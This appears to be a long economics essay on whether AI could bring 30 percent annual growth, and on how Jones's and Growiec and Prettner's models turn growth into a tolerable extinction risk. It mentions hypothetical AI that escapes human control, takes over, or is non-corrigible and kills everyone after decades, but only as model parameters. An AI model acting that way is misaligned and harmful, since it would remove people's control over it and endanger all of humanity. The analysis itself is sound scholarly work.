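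Even so, 3.5 percent is a surprisingly low forecast for this scenario. If robots that could work in any factory were as cheap as human workers by 2030, companies would have two decades to install them before 2050, the forecast year. Growth would stay at 3.5 percent only if adoption were very slow or the tasks still left to humans severely limited output. The economists may be right about one or both, but they may also have stayed close to familiar growth rates because nobody has seen an economy like this. Another reason for caution is that only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey, although weighting the economists' answers to match those invited changed the results little.

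Karger and colleagues also examined why the forecasts differed, and found that respondents disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly it would arrive. This goes against O'Neill and colleagues' explanation. If Karger and colleagues are right, more capable AI models will not be enough to settle the argument about growth.

### Forecasting sites

The closest open forecasting question, on Metaculus (2020), is whether world output will rise by 30 percent or more in at least one of the 15 years after someone develops human-level AI. In 2025, its 174 forecasters put the chance at 58 percent, similar to Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds.

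Other Metaculus forecasts are hard to reconcile with this one. Forecasters answering Barnett's *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* (2020) expected 3.8 percent. On a related question, 51 forecasters put the fastest single year of the century at 11.2 percent, with a range from 7.2 to 30.1 percent. If that range covers the middle half of the probability, as Metaculus ranges usually do, they saw about a one in four chance of a year above 30 percent. That fits with the 58 percent only if human-level AI has about a 43 percent chance of arriving in time. Yet by April 2026 Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in 2032. Different people answered each question, and few had much reason to check that the answers agreed.

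Traders on two small play-money markets were also fairly optimistic in 2025. They put the chance of a "yes" at 25 percent for *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2035?* and at 45 percent for the same question with a 2043 deadline. A single year of growth that fast would be enough for a "yes".

### The interest-rate test

People who buy government bonds do risk real money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, can show whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and good reason to borrow. When many people want to borrow and few want to lend, the interest rate rises. In the simplest model, the real rate is

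r = ρ + γg

where ρ is the discount rate, γ is the curvature of utility and g is the growth of consumption per person. (Chow and colleagues write 1/σ for γ, and their σ is not the elasticity between tasks.)

Suppose ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1, and everyone is sure their consumption will grow by 30 percent a year. An extra dollar next year would then be worth 1/1.3, or 77 percent, as much to them as a dollar now. Discounting at ρ reduces this to 76 percent. A lender would want about $1.31 next year for each dollar lent today, so the real interest rate would be 31 percent. If people expected 1 percent growth, the rate would be 2 percent.

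Inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds paid a real rate of about 2.5 percent in 2025. Long-term yields have risen since then, but only slightly compared with the rise that a firm expectation of 30 percent growth would require. The simple formula isn't precise enough to interpret small differences. With Growiec and Prettner's values, a discount rate of 3 percent and γ of 1.5, it gives a real rate of 48 percent for an economy growing at 30 percent a year. It also gives 5.6 percent for an economy growing at 1.75 percent, about twice what the bonds paid.

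The 31 percent rate also requires certainty that growth will explode. A bond makes the same payment whether or not growth explodes, but bondholders will hardly value the payment if explosive growth has made them rich. The bond's price therefore depends almost entirely on the chance that growth stays normal. If that chance is 90 percent, a 30-year bond loses only about a tenth of its value, which raises its yield by about a third of a percentage point a year.

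The next table applies the same theory to a 30-year bond, with ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year for the first ten years, then by either 2 or 30 percent a year for the next 20.

| Chance that growth rises to 30 percent | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.4 percent |
| One in three | 4.3 percent |
| 50 percent | 5.3 percent |
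| 90 percent | 10.6 percent |
| 100 percent | 21.7 percent |

Current interest rates are therefore strong evidence that investors as a group do not confidently expect 30 percent growth within a few decades. They are much weaker evidence against a 10 percent chance of such growth, Davidson's minimum for this century, because that chance would move long-term rates by only a third of a percentage point, and many other things can move them that much.

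A bond payment is worthless if nobody is alive to receive it, so an extinction risk of 1 percent a year raises the real interest rate by about one percentage point. The prospect of explosive growth has almost the same effect, so low rates are evidence against both. But a sharp rise in rates would not show whether investors expected faster growth or feared extinction, and deciding how much extinction risk to accept for faster growth depends on telling the two apart.

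### When the test could fail

Chow and colleagues tested whether growth and interest rates move together in 89 countries. They measured real rates using inflation-protected bonds where countries issued them, and estimated them elsewhere using surveys of expected inflation. Long-term real rates were higher when people expected faster growth. The result supports the theory over the range of growth that countries have experienced, which is far below 30 percent.

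The theory requires that an extra dollar becomes less valuable as people get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". An economy can grow by making more of the same goods or by inventing new ones. If AI led to a treatment that added decades of healthy life, people might want to save for it, even if they expected to be much richer when it arrived. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep interest rates low during very fast growth. Rates could also stay low if people cared only about how their consumption compared with other people's, because growth that made everyone richer would not change their reasons for saving.

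Unequal gains could also keep interest rates low. If AI made the owners of AI companies extremely rich while most savers expected lower wages, those savers would want to save more. Uncertainty about growth can also make people save as a precaution, even if everyone expects the same average growth.

Investors could also be wrong. In their original forum post, Chow and colleagues concluded that low rates mean either that transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or that markets greatly underestimate how soon it will come. Someone who thinks the market is wrong can bet on higher rates, but the bet may lose money for years before it pays. If it does pay, money will matter much less by then or everyone will be dead. A few investors who expect explosive growth may therefore have little effect on bond prices.

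### How bond prices have reacted to AI

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how bond yields changed around 30 major AI model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was statistically significant only for releases that coincided with Metaculus forecasters bringing forward their predicted date for general AI. In theory, yields should rise if new models make investors expect much faster growth.

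The simplest model, with γ at 2, can explain lower yields if the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases, this adds up to about 1.5 percentage points, which would be most of normal growth. It is hard to believe investors became so pessimistic while paying record prices for AI companies' shares. The model can also explain lower yields if each release reduced the yearly chance of extinction or of unlimited abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. That is odd too, because news of faster AI progress would more naturally raise both chances.

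Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations compatible with higher growth. The gains might go to rich households that save much of their income, which would increase demand for safe bonds. Faster growth would also raise tax revenue and make government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield on it. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues for the second explanation and suggests that investors may have raised their growth forecasts modestly.

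Over longer periods, however, other forces may push yields up. Reuters columnist Mike Dolan argued in 2026 that AI companies' spending plans might be one reason long-term yields were rising. Building data centres uses up savings, so it can raise interest rates even if nobody expects explosive growth. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that policymakers at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, have also debated how AI affects the general level of interest rates.

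Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, and extinction would end those profits. Chow and colleagues therefore consider stocks a poor guide to expectations of transformative AI. A boom in AI shares may show only that investors expect a few companies to earn a great deal.

### Growth, investment and adoption so far

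The American economy grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, according to the figures Karger and colleagues gave their survey respondents. Output per hour of work rose by about 1.9 percent a year. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that more workers and more capital do not explain, rose by about 1 percent a year. The computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, and economists in the survey expected AI to add about half as much by 2030.

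Part of recent growth comes from building AI, whether or not anyone becomes more productive by using it. Epoch AI estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested about $448 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres. That equals about 1.5 percent of American GDP, although some of the construction was abroad. Investment adds to growth only in years when it rises, and imported chips do not count as American output. If the five companies raised their spending by half in one year, they would add at most about 0.75 percentage points to that year's growth.

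Generative AI assisted with only an estimated 3.35 percent of American work hours in 2024, and economists in the survey expected that share to reach about 10 percent by 2030. Even if AI had doubled what people produced in those hours in 2024, total output would have seen a one-time increase of a little over 3 percent.

Software development is a good place to look for larger effects, because programmers adopted AI early and current models are good at writing code. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Programmers still have to decide what to build, check the code and find people who want to use it. In the bottleneck formula with σ at 0.5, a 180 percent increase in coding would raise releases by 30 percent if writing code made up a little over a third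 of the work of releasing software.

This is also why better scores on AI benchmarks are weak evidence of faster growth. METR found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster towards the end. O'Neill and colleagues extrapolate this to models roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, by 2030, though they caution that the trend may not apply to real-world work. Even if it does, "5,000 times as capable" means that AI can complete tasks 5,000 times as long, and a company using it might not even double its output. Benchmarks also favour tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to score, while much of the remaining work in a business has neither.

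Slow growth today is equally weak evidence against explosive growth after full automation. If σ is 0.5 and people stay in their old jobs, unlimited automation of the first 5 percent of tasks raises output by only about 5 percent, while going from 90 to 95 percent doubles output. An economy heading for 30 percent growth could therefore look almost normal until machines did a large share of its work.

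Current data are more useful for judging near-term forecasts than distant ones. O'Neill and colleagues' version of Aschenbrenner's scenario has world growth of 15 percent in 2027, which would require an unprecedented acceleration within months. If growth stays near 3 percent through 2030, Aschenbrenner's timing will have been wrong, but Korinek and Suh's 18 percent growth after two decades of automation will still be possible.

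## How Jones's model turns growth into tolerable extinction risk

The uncertainty about 30 percent growth matters more if the tolerable extinction risk falls sharply when growth is slower. Charles Jones built two models, and the size of this fall differs between them. In the first, AI is dangerous for as long as people run it, and they can switch it off. In the second, people face the extinction risk once, at the start, and if they survive they keep the faster growth forever. His results use 10 percent growth, but his formulas work for any rate. The thresholds below come from his 2023 working paper, which *American Economic Review: Insights* later published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

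### Running AI until it is no longer worth the danger

In Jones's model, people run AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at rate g, and each year there is a chance h that everyone dies. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times today's level, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−hT). To keep the math simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once. The survivors then switch the AI off and consume the same amount every year forever.

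One more year of AI brings a chance h of losing well-being u(c), so its expected cost is h·u(c). It also raises consumption by g·c, and this extra consumption is worth g·c·u′(c). People should stop when the cost equals the benefit:

h·u(c) = g·c·u′(c)

Since v is u(c)/(u′(c)·c), the stopping rule is simply

v = g/h

The discount rate and the size of the population drop out, because they scale the cost and the benefit equally.

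The average American's v is about 6, and it rises as people get richer if γ is 1 or more. At a v of 6, a 1 percent chance of losing a year of life is as bad as losing 6 percent of a year's consumption, so a year of growth has to add more than that. AI is therefore worth switching on only if g/h starts above 6. With an annual risk of 1 percent, AI that makes the economy grow by less than 6 percent a year should never run. With an annual risk of 2 percent, the minimum growth rate is 12 percent. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", so the ratio is more useful than either minimum.

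By the same rule, the highest annual risk that growth can justify is 0.5 percent for growth of 3 percent, 1.7 percent for growth of 10 percent and 5 percent for growth of 30 percent. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected growth of about 3.5 percent if AI progressed rapidly. Even if AI caused all of that growth, it would justify an annual risk of only about 0.6 percent.

These figures are for an American with average consumption. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much has a v of 2.5 and would accept a 1 percent annual extinction risk from AI if it brought more than 2.5 percent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would need more than 13 percent growth. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the growth they would need differs much less, at 5.3 and 6.7 percent. Rich and poor people could therefore disagree about whether to run the same AI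 even if they agreed on how dangerous it is.

### How long to run it

With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, people should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. If utility is logarithmic, v rises by 1 each time consumption is multiplied by e, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years and brings a 33 percent chance of extinction. American output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series where Jones presented the model in 2023, compares the 55-fold increase to the growth of the last 2,000 years.

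If γ is 2, then v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. v reaches 10 when consumption is 57 percent higher than today, which takes four and a half years. People should switch the AI off then, having accepted a total extinction risk of 4 percent. If γ is 3, they should switch it off in less than two and a half years, with a total risk of 2 percent.

Jones published results only for 10 percent growth. The other rows of this table were recalculated with his formula, all using an annual risk of 1 percent.

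| Growth with AI | γ = 1: years of use, total risk | γ = 2: years of use, total risk | γ = 3: years of use, total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | never switch on | never switch on | never switch on |
| 7 percent | 14 years, 13 percent | 1.9 years, 1.9 percent | 1.0 years, 1.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 40 years, 33 percent | 4.5 years, 4.4 percent | 2.4 years, 2.4 percent |
| 20 percent | 70 years, 50 percent | 5.5 years, 5.3 percent | 2.9 years, 2.8 percent |
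| 30 percent | 80 years, 55 percent | 5.0 years, 4.8 percent | 2.6 years, 2.5 percent |

With γ at 2 or 3, people accept slightly less total risk at 30 percent growth than at 20 percent. Faster growth makes it worth aiming for a higher level of consumption, but it also gets people to any given level sooner. With γ at 2, tripling growth from 10 to 30 percent raises the target from 1.6 to 4.4 times today's consumption, yet people run the AI for only about five months longer. The total risk is a poor measure of how attractive the AI is, because at 30 percent growth people take about the same risk as at 10 percent but end up almost three times as rich.

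### Two assumptions that flatter slow growth or fast growth

In the first model, consumption never grows again after people switch the AI off. This makes AI look better than it should, because the economy would presumably have grown without it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, adds 2 percent growth in the years without AI and spreads the danger over time. In one of its cases, the best time to switch the AI off drops from 37 years to 15.

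The post calls the effect on most running times modest, but the same change greatly raises the minimum growth rate needed to justify running AI. With logarithmic utility, an annual risk of 1 percent and a discount rate of 2 percent, AI now adds only g minus 2 percent to growth, and extinction destroys a future in which people would have become richer anyway. Each lost year therefore counts as seven years' consumption instead of six, and the minimum growth rate becomes 2 + 7 = 9 percent instead of 6. With γ at 2, it rises to 15 percent, because people who are getting richer anyway have less use for the extra consumption. On these recalculated figures, AI that brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk is worth running for a while if utility is logarithmic, but not at all if γ is 2.

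The other assumption is that the annual risk is the same whether the economy grows by 10 percent a year or 30. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the risk that builds up every month a powerful model is in use from the risk that comes with each step to a more capable model, however long the step takes. Taking the same steps more slowly increases the first risk and leaves the second unchanged.

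Jones's h is entirely of the first kind, which favours fast growth because reaching a given level of consumption sooner means fewer years of risk. Suppose instead that the risk comes with progress, so that an AI that triples the growth rate also triples the annual risk. The ratio g/h then stays the same, and so does the total risk that people should accept. Growth of 30 percent with a 3 percent annual risk justifies the same total as 10 percent with 1 percent. There is also no longer a minimum growth rate. The decision depends on how much risk comes with each 1 percent rise in consumption, and at a v of 6 people should initially accept no more than about 0.17 percent.

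In practice, AI would probably bring both a constant annual danger, such as terrorists using it to design a virus, and a one-time danger, such as the first system able to escape human control. The minimum growth rate is a sound rule for someone who expects the annual danger, but a much weaker one for someone who mainly fears the one-time danger.

### One gamble for permanently faster growth

The second model is closer to that fear. The danger strikes only once, at deployment, and kills everyone with probability δ. If people survive, consumption grows at rate g for ever, instead of at g₀, the rate without AI. The threshold formula is the same as before, with total welfare W now written as a function of the growth rate:

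δ* = 1 − W(g₀)/W(g)

When γ is above 1 and today's consumption is set to 1, total welfare is

W(g) = ū/r − 1 ÷ [(γ − 1) × (r + (γ − 1)g)]

Here ū = v + 1/(γ − 1) is the ceiling on yearly well-being. The first term is the welfare people would have if they lived at the ceiling from today on. The second term subtracts what they lose while approaching it, and faster growth makes this loss smaller.

The rate r is ρ − b + m, where b is the birth rate and m is the death rate. Births lower r because population growth means more people in the future, and deaths raise it. Jones sets both ρ − b and m at 1 percent, so r is 2 percent. A death rate of 1 percent corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years. He assumes 2 percent growth without AI and sets v to 6.

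With γ at 2, the ceiling is 7, and the case he published for 10 percent growth works out as follows:

1. Living at the ceiling for ever would be worth 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350.
2. Without AI, the shortfall is 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so total welfare is 325.
3. With AI, the shortfall is 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, so total welfare is 341.7.
4. The threshold is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9 percent.

The next table shows the same calculation for other growth rates. Jones published the values for 10 percent and infinite growth, except those in the γ = 1.5 column. The other values are new calculations with his formula and settings. He uses γ = 1.01 to approximate logarithmic utility because his formula divides by γ − 1, which would be zero for exactly logarithmic utility.

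| Growth with AI | γ = 1.01 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 6.5 percent | 2.8 percent | 1.5 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 5 percent | 17 percent | 6.3 percent | 3.2 percent | 1.3 percent |
| 10 percent | 35 percent | 10 percent | 4.9 percent | 1.9 percent |
| 20 percent | 54 percent | 13 percent | 5.9 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 30 percent | 63 percent | 14 percent | 6.3 percent | 2.3 percent |
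| Infinite at once | 93 percent | 17 percent | 7.1 percent | 2.6 percent |

Jones's (2025) slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give a cutoff of "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3. That fits γ = 3, but the working paper's cutoff for γ = 2 is more than twice that. All these cutoffs leave out the possibility that AI could lengthen people's lives. Including it raises them considerably.

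Gan analyses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk from each leading AI company at 1 percent a month. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. A company that ran the maximum risk throughout would expose humanity to a total risk of about 16 percent. Even infinite growth would not justify that risk if γ is 2, though 5 percent growth would be enough if utility is nearly logarithmic.

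### Why 10 percent is almost as good as 30

With γ at 2, each doubling of consumption halves the gap between people's well-being and the ceiling. The first doubling comes only about five years later at 10 percent growth than at 30 percent, a delay that matters little when r is only 2 percent. At 3 percent growth, the first doubling takes 23 years, just 12 fewer than it would without any AI, so AI adds relatively little.

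In the worked example, the welfare shortfall without AI is 25, so faster growth can add at most that much. Growth of 3 percent a year recovers 5 of the 25, 10 percent recovers almost 17, and 30 percent recovers about 22. Raising growth from 2 to 3 percent justifies an extinction risk of 1.5 percent, while raising it from 20 to 30 percent justifies another 0.4 percentage points.

Cutting growth from 30 to 10 percent therefore lowers the γ = 2 threshold by less than a quarter, while cutting it from 30 to 3 percent lowers it by three quarters. At γ = 2, it makes little difference to the threshold whether Aschenbrenner's forecast of 30 percent or Amodei's of 10 to 15 percent is more accurate. It matters much more whether growth reaches either of those forecasts or only the 3 or 4 percent that some economists expect.

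With nearly logarithmic utility, every step matters. Cutting growth from 30 to 10 percent lowers the threshold from 63 to 35 percent, and cutting it to 3 percent removes nine tenths. When γ is exactly 1 and Jones's other settings stay the same, the threshold simplifies to

δ* = (g − 0.02)/(g + 0.12)

With logarithmic utility, the tolerable extinction risk is 36 percent for growth of 10 percent and 67 percent for growth of 30 percent. It approaches 100 percent as growth rises further, because logarithmic utility has no ceiling. Jones dislikes the implication that almost certain extinction is worth accepting for a small chance of infinite consumption, and this is one of his reasons for preferring a γ above 1.

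In Jones's model, 10 percent growth justifies about two thirds as much extinction risk as infinite consumption when γ is 2, and little more than a third as much when γ is near 1. These results don't fully match his statement that 10 percent growth "would be just as good as a singularity", which appears in the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*

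The high thresholds near γ = 1 depend on levels of consumption that nobody has experienced. If utility is logarithmic up to 100 times today's American average, or about $4 million a year, and extra consumption adds nothing after that, the threshold for 30 percent growth falls from 67 to 30 percent, and for 10 percent growth from 36 to 22 percent. More than half of the risk that 30 percent growth seemed to justify came from the value of consumption above this cap. With γ at 2, the same cap lowers the threshold for 30 percent growth only from 6.3 to 6.2 percent.

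This makes the bounded results more reliable in one respect. With γ at 2, three quarters of the possible gain in yearly well-being comes from raising consumption from $40,000 to $160,000. Plenty of people live at both levels, so researchers can at least study how much better off the second group is, which they can't do for people in an economy 700 times as rich as today's.

### What people's choices reveal about γ

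The curvature γ matters more than any plausible disagreement about growth above 10 percent. At 30 percent growth, raising γ from 1.01 to 2 cuts the tolerable extinction risk tenfold. With γ at 2, raising growth from 10 percent to any higher rate increases the tolerable risk by less than half. Growiec and Prettner consider values of γ from 0.7 to 2 and treat 1.5 as empirically reasonable, citing the economists Robert Hall, Raj Chetty and Fatih Guvenen. In Jones's second model, a γ of 1.5 gives a tolerable extinction risk of 14 percent at 30 percent growth and 10 percent at 10 percent growth. Some AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk fall within these limits, and others exceed them.

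The studies behind such values measure different things. Chetty looked at how people's working hours respond to pay. People do not work much less when their wages rise, as they would if an extra dollar quickly lost its value as they got richer, so he concluded that γ is below 2. Hall studied saving and found in 1988 that people hardly change the timing of their consumption when interest rates change. In the utility functions that Jones uses, this implies a γ of about 10 or more, far outside Growiec and Prettner's range. With γ at 10, Jones's formula gives a threshold of less than 0.2 percent even for 30 percent growth.

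The estimates can differ this much partly because a single parameter in these models, γ, determines how willing people are to let their consumption vary over time, how much financial risk they will accept, and how much they value a richer future compared with survival. A person could be relaxed about irregular income and still very cautious about death. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this problem and call the use of such utility functions for extinction risk "uncharted territory".

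The value that poor people place on their lives is another reason to doubt a high γ. Jones chooses ū so that v is 6 at the average American's consumption of about $40,000. If the same function with γ at 2 applied to everyone, anyone who consumed less than about $5,700 a year would have negative well-being and be better off dead. Billions of people live on less than that, and they plainly want to go on living. The threshold is about $11,000 with γ at 3, $2,500 with γ at 1.5, and about $100 with logarithmic utility.

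So either γ is closer to 1 than to 2, or utility does not have the same curvature at every level of consumption. The second seems more likely to me. Each doubling of consumption may help people about equally while they are escaping poverty, and much less once they are rich. Then γ would be near 1 at low incomes and higher at American incomes. The figures for γ = 2 could still be about right for rich countries, but they would understate the value of growth for most of the world's people.

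The tolerable risk also depends on whose γ is used. Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. Growiec and Prettner likewise expect that a few political leaders or company heads will make the decision, and they suggest that a γ of 1 or less could represent such people. Using a γ that low may help predict what the companies will do, but it doesn't give everyone else a reason to accept a threshold of 63 percent instead of 6.

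### Personal risks and the survival of humanity

Both models infer the value of humanity's survival from the choices people make about their own safety. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a job with an added 1 in 10,000 chance of death, economists infer that they value a life at $10 million. Jones's v of 6 comes from a figure of this kind. In his 2025 slides, he applies the $10 million figure to a 1 percent risk and concludes that each person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid it. But this risk is a hundred times larger than the worker's, and it threatens the worker's children, friends and country at the same time.

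Jones acknowledges that his models treat the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but many people think the second is far worse, and he notes that their view would lead to lower thresholds. Survivors of the first disaster could raise children and rebuild, while the second might leave nobody to do so. His formula counts the well-being of future generations, with a discount, but gives no extra weight to the end of everything they might have continued.

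Growiec and Prettner make a related argument in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025). People who care about their descendants can partly insure against their own death by having children, but not against extinction. Evolution may therefore have made us more averse to extinction than to individual death, since a family line can survive the loss of many members but not of everyone. If so, people would accept a smaller risk of extinction than the risk of death they accept at work or on the road.

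In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner propose accounting for this extra aversion to extinction by raising the discount rate. That might work for a danger that builds up over centuries, but it has the opposite of the intended effect for a one-off risk at deployment, because a higher discount rate makes the lost future less valuable. In Jones's second model, with 10 percent growth and γ = 2, doubling r to 4 percent raises the tolerable risk from 4.9 to 5.7 percent, so people who feared extinction more would accept a higher risk of it.

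A more direct adjustment is to treat extinction as worse, say ten times as bad as losing all the welfare people would have had without AI. With γ at 2, the threshold then falls from 6.3 to about 0.7 percent for 30 percent growth, from 4.9 to 0.5 percent for 10 percent growth, and from 1.5 to 0.15 percent for 3 percent growth. All three thresholds shrink by roughly the same factor, so the step from 30 to 10 percent growth still matters much less than the step from 10 to 3.

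With nearly logarithmic utility, the same adjustment lowers the threshold for 30 percent growth from 63 to 15 percent and the threshold for 10 percent growth from 35 to 5 percent. Slowing growth from 30 to 10 percent therefore cuts the threshold by two-thirds, compared with a little under half without the adjustment. Someone who has logarithmic utility and is especially averse to extinction thus has the most reason to care whether growth would really reach 30 percent.

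## Growiec and Prettner's thresholds from 5 to 40 percent growth

With γ at 1.5 and growth of 30 percent a year, Jones's formula gives a tolerable extinction risk of 14 percent. Growiec and Prettner use the same γ and growth rate and get 0.28 percent, a fiftieth of that. Nearly all of the gap comes from the different values the two calculations use for a year of human life. The growth rate can't explain it, because slower growth lowers both figures in similar proportion.

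The results below are from the April 2026 version of the paper, which Growiec lists as published in the journal *Economic Modelling*. Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who chooses for everyone. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year and AI poses no extinction risk. After a takeover, it grows by between 5 and 40 percent a year if people survive. Well-being from a year of life is

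u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) ÷ (1 − γ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence. Someone at subsistence has a C of 1 and well-being of zero, the same as being dead.

### Extinction at the moment of takeover

In the simplest case, the AI either kills everyone at once or never harms anyone. The table shows the highest chance of immediate extinction that the planner would accept at a discount rate of 3 percent.

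| Growth with AI | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 8.7 percent | 0.11 percent | 0.0005 percent |
| 10 percent | 19.5 percent | 0.18 percent | 0.0009 percent |
| 20 percent | 35 percent | 0.25 percent | 0.0011 percent |
| 30 percent | 45 percent | 0.28 percent | 0.0012 percent |
| 40 percent | 53 percent | 0.30 percent | 0.0012 percent |

When γ is 1, cutting growth from 30 to 5 percent lowers the tolerable extinction risk by four fifths. When γ is 1.5, the same cut lowers it by a little over 60 percent, but the planner's decision hardly depends on the growth rate. Even infinite consumption from the first day would justify a risk of only 0.36 percent, so a planner who thinks the risk is 1 percent would refuse TAI at any growth rate.

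The table starts at 5 percent growth, above the 3.5 percent that economists in Karger and colleagues' study expected if AI progressed rapidly. At 3.5 percent growth, the same formula gives a threshold of 4.9 percent for γ = 1 and 0.07 percent for γ = 1.5.

Growiec and Prettner also try a γ of 0.7, where the value of an extra dollar falls so slowly as people get richer that total welfare can be infinite even after discounting. The threshold for acceptable extinction risk is then 40 percent for growth of 5 percent, and the formula gives 88 percent for growth of 9 percent. From 10 percent growth upwards, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. The threshold therefore varies widely within a range of growth rates that many people consider possible.

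Besides misprinting the baseline threshold as 0.0028 percent, the paper mistakenly lists 0.0017 for both 5 and 10 percent growth in its table of one-off thresholds, when γ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 1 percent. The formula gives 0.0011 for 5 percent growth, and the matching entry in a neighbouring table, which adds a tiny delayed risk, is also about 0.0011. Neither error affects the conclusions.

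### Extinction at a known date

In the planner's second problem, extinction is certain but comes a fixed number of years after the takeover. Until then, people enjoy the faster growth. The next table gives the earliest extinction date at which the planner would still choose TAI, again with a discount rate of 3 percent.

| Growth with AI | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 92 years | 228 years | 404 years |
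| 10 percent | 68 years | 210 years | 389 years |
| 30 percent | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
| 40 percent | 37 years | 194 years | 378 years |

With logarithmic utility and 30 percent growth, the planner accepts the end of humanity after 42 years, by which time people would consume about 300,000 times as much as today. With 5 percent growth, the planner requires 50 more years.

The two tables contain nearly the same information, although growth looks less important in the second, where the date moves by only 33 years between 30 and 5 percent growth with γ at 1.5. The tables match so closely because people in this calculation live so near the ceiling on well-being that every year is worth about the same, apart from discounting. At a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after year 196 carries 0.28 percent of the total weight of the future, which is also the risk of immediate extinction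 that 30 percent growth would justify. Everything after year 228 carries 0.11 percent, the threshold for 5 percent growth. Halving the tolerable risk postpones the acceptable date by about 23 years, whatever the initial risk.

A more patient planner accepts a higher risk of immediate extinction but requires delayed extinction to come later. With logarithmic utility and 30 percent growth, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1 percent raises the acceptable risk from 45 to 69 percent, because the rich future after a successful takeover counts for more. It also raises the minimum time between takeover and extinction from 42 to 85 years, because the centuries lost to extinction count for more too.

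Growiec and Prettner's third problem combines the first two. An AI may start with good goals but be unable to correct them when circumstances change, a flaw they call non-corrigibility. They suppose that a non-corrigible AI kills everyone after 50 years, and that there is also a 0.003 percent chance of immediate extinction. With γ at 1.5, the planner accepts at most a 1.2 percent chance of non-corrigibility for 30 percent growth and a 0.5 percent chance for 5 percent growth. These limits are more than four times as high as those for immediate extinction, because the planner gives the years after the fiftieth only 22 percent of the total weight.

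### Why the thresholds are so far below Jones's

Jones adds a constant to his utility function so that a year of an average American's life is worth six years of consumption whatever γ is. Growiec and Prettner's function has no such constant, so the value of a life-year depends on how far above subsistence people are when the AI takes over. The published thresholds imply that they are very far above it. The following steps are an inference from those thresholds.

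1. When γ is 1, the threshold formula simplifies to δ* = (g − g₀) ÷ (ρ × ln C₀ + g), where C₀ is consumption at takeover as a multiple of subsistence.
2. For 30 percent growth, the unrounded threshold is 0.4536. Setting g to 0.30, g₀ to 0.0175 and ρ to 0.03 gives ln C₀ = 10.76, so C₀ is about 47,000.
3. The same C₀ reproduces the thresholds for the other values of γ, including 0.28 percent for γ = 1.5 and 0.0012 percent for γ = 2.
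4. With this C₀, the value of a life-year, v, comes to ln C₀, or about 11 years of consumption, when γ is 1. It comes to 2√C₀ − 2, or about 430 years, when γ is 1.5, and to C₀ − 1, or about 47,000 years, when γ is 2.

If an average American consumes $40,000 a year, a C₀ of 47,000 implies that bare subsistence costs about 85 cents a year, which is too little to live on. The calculation may have used an American's yearly consumption in dollars, which is roughly 47,000, without dividing it by the cost of subsistence. This is a guess, but the replication files that Growiec and Prettner posted in May 2026 should show whether it is right.

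The implied values of life are far higher than people's behaviour suggests. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is worth about $17 million, so the life of someone with 40 years left would be worth almost $700 million. They would want about $69,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, compared with $1,000 for a worker with Jones's valuation of life. With γ at 2, they would want $7.5 million to accept the same risk.

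The two models agree almost exactly about the value of faster growth. This is easiest to see by measuring welfare in years of present consumption, counting each unit at what an extra dollar is worth today. With γ at 1.5, raising growth from 1.75 to 30 percent for ever is then worth

2 ÷ (0.03 + 0.00875) − 2 ÷ (0.03 + 0.15) = 51.6 − 11.1 = 40.5 years of consumption.

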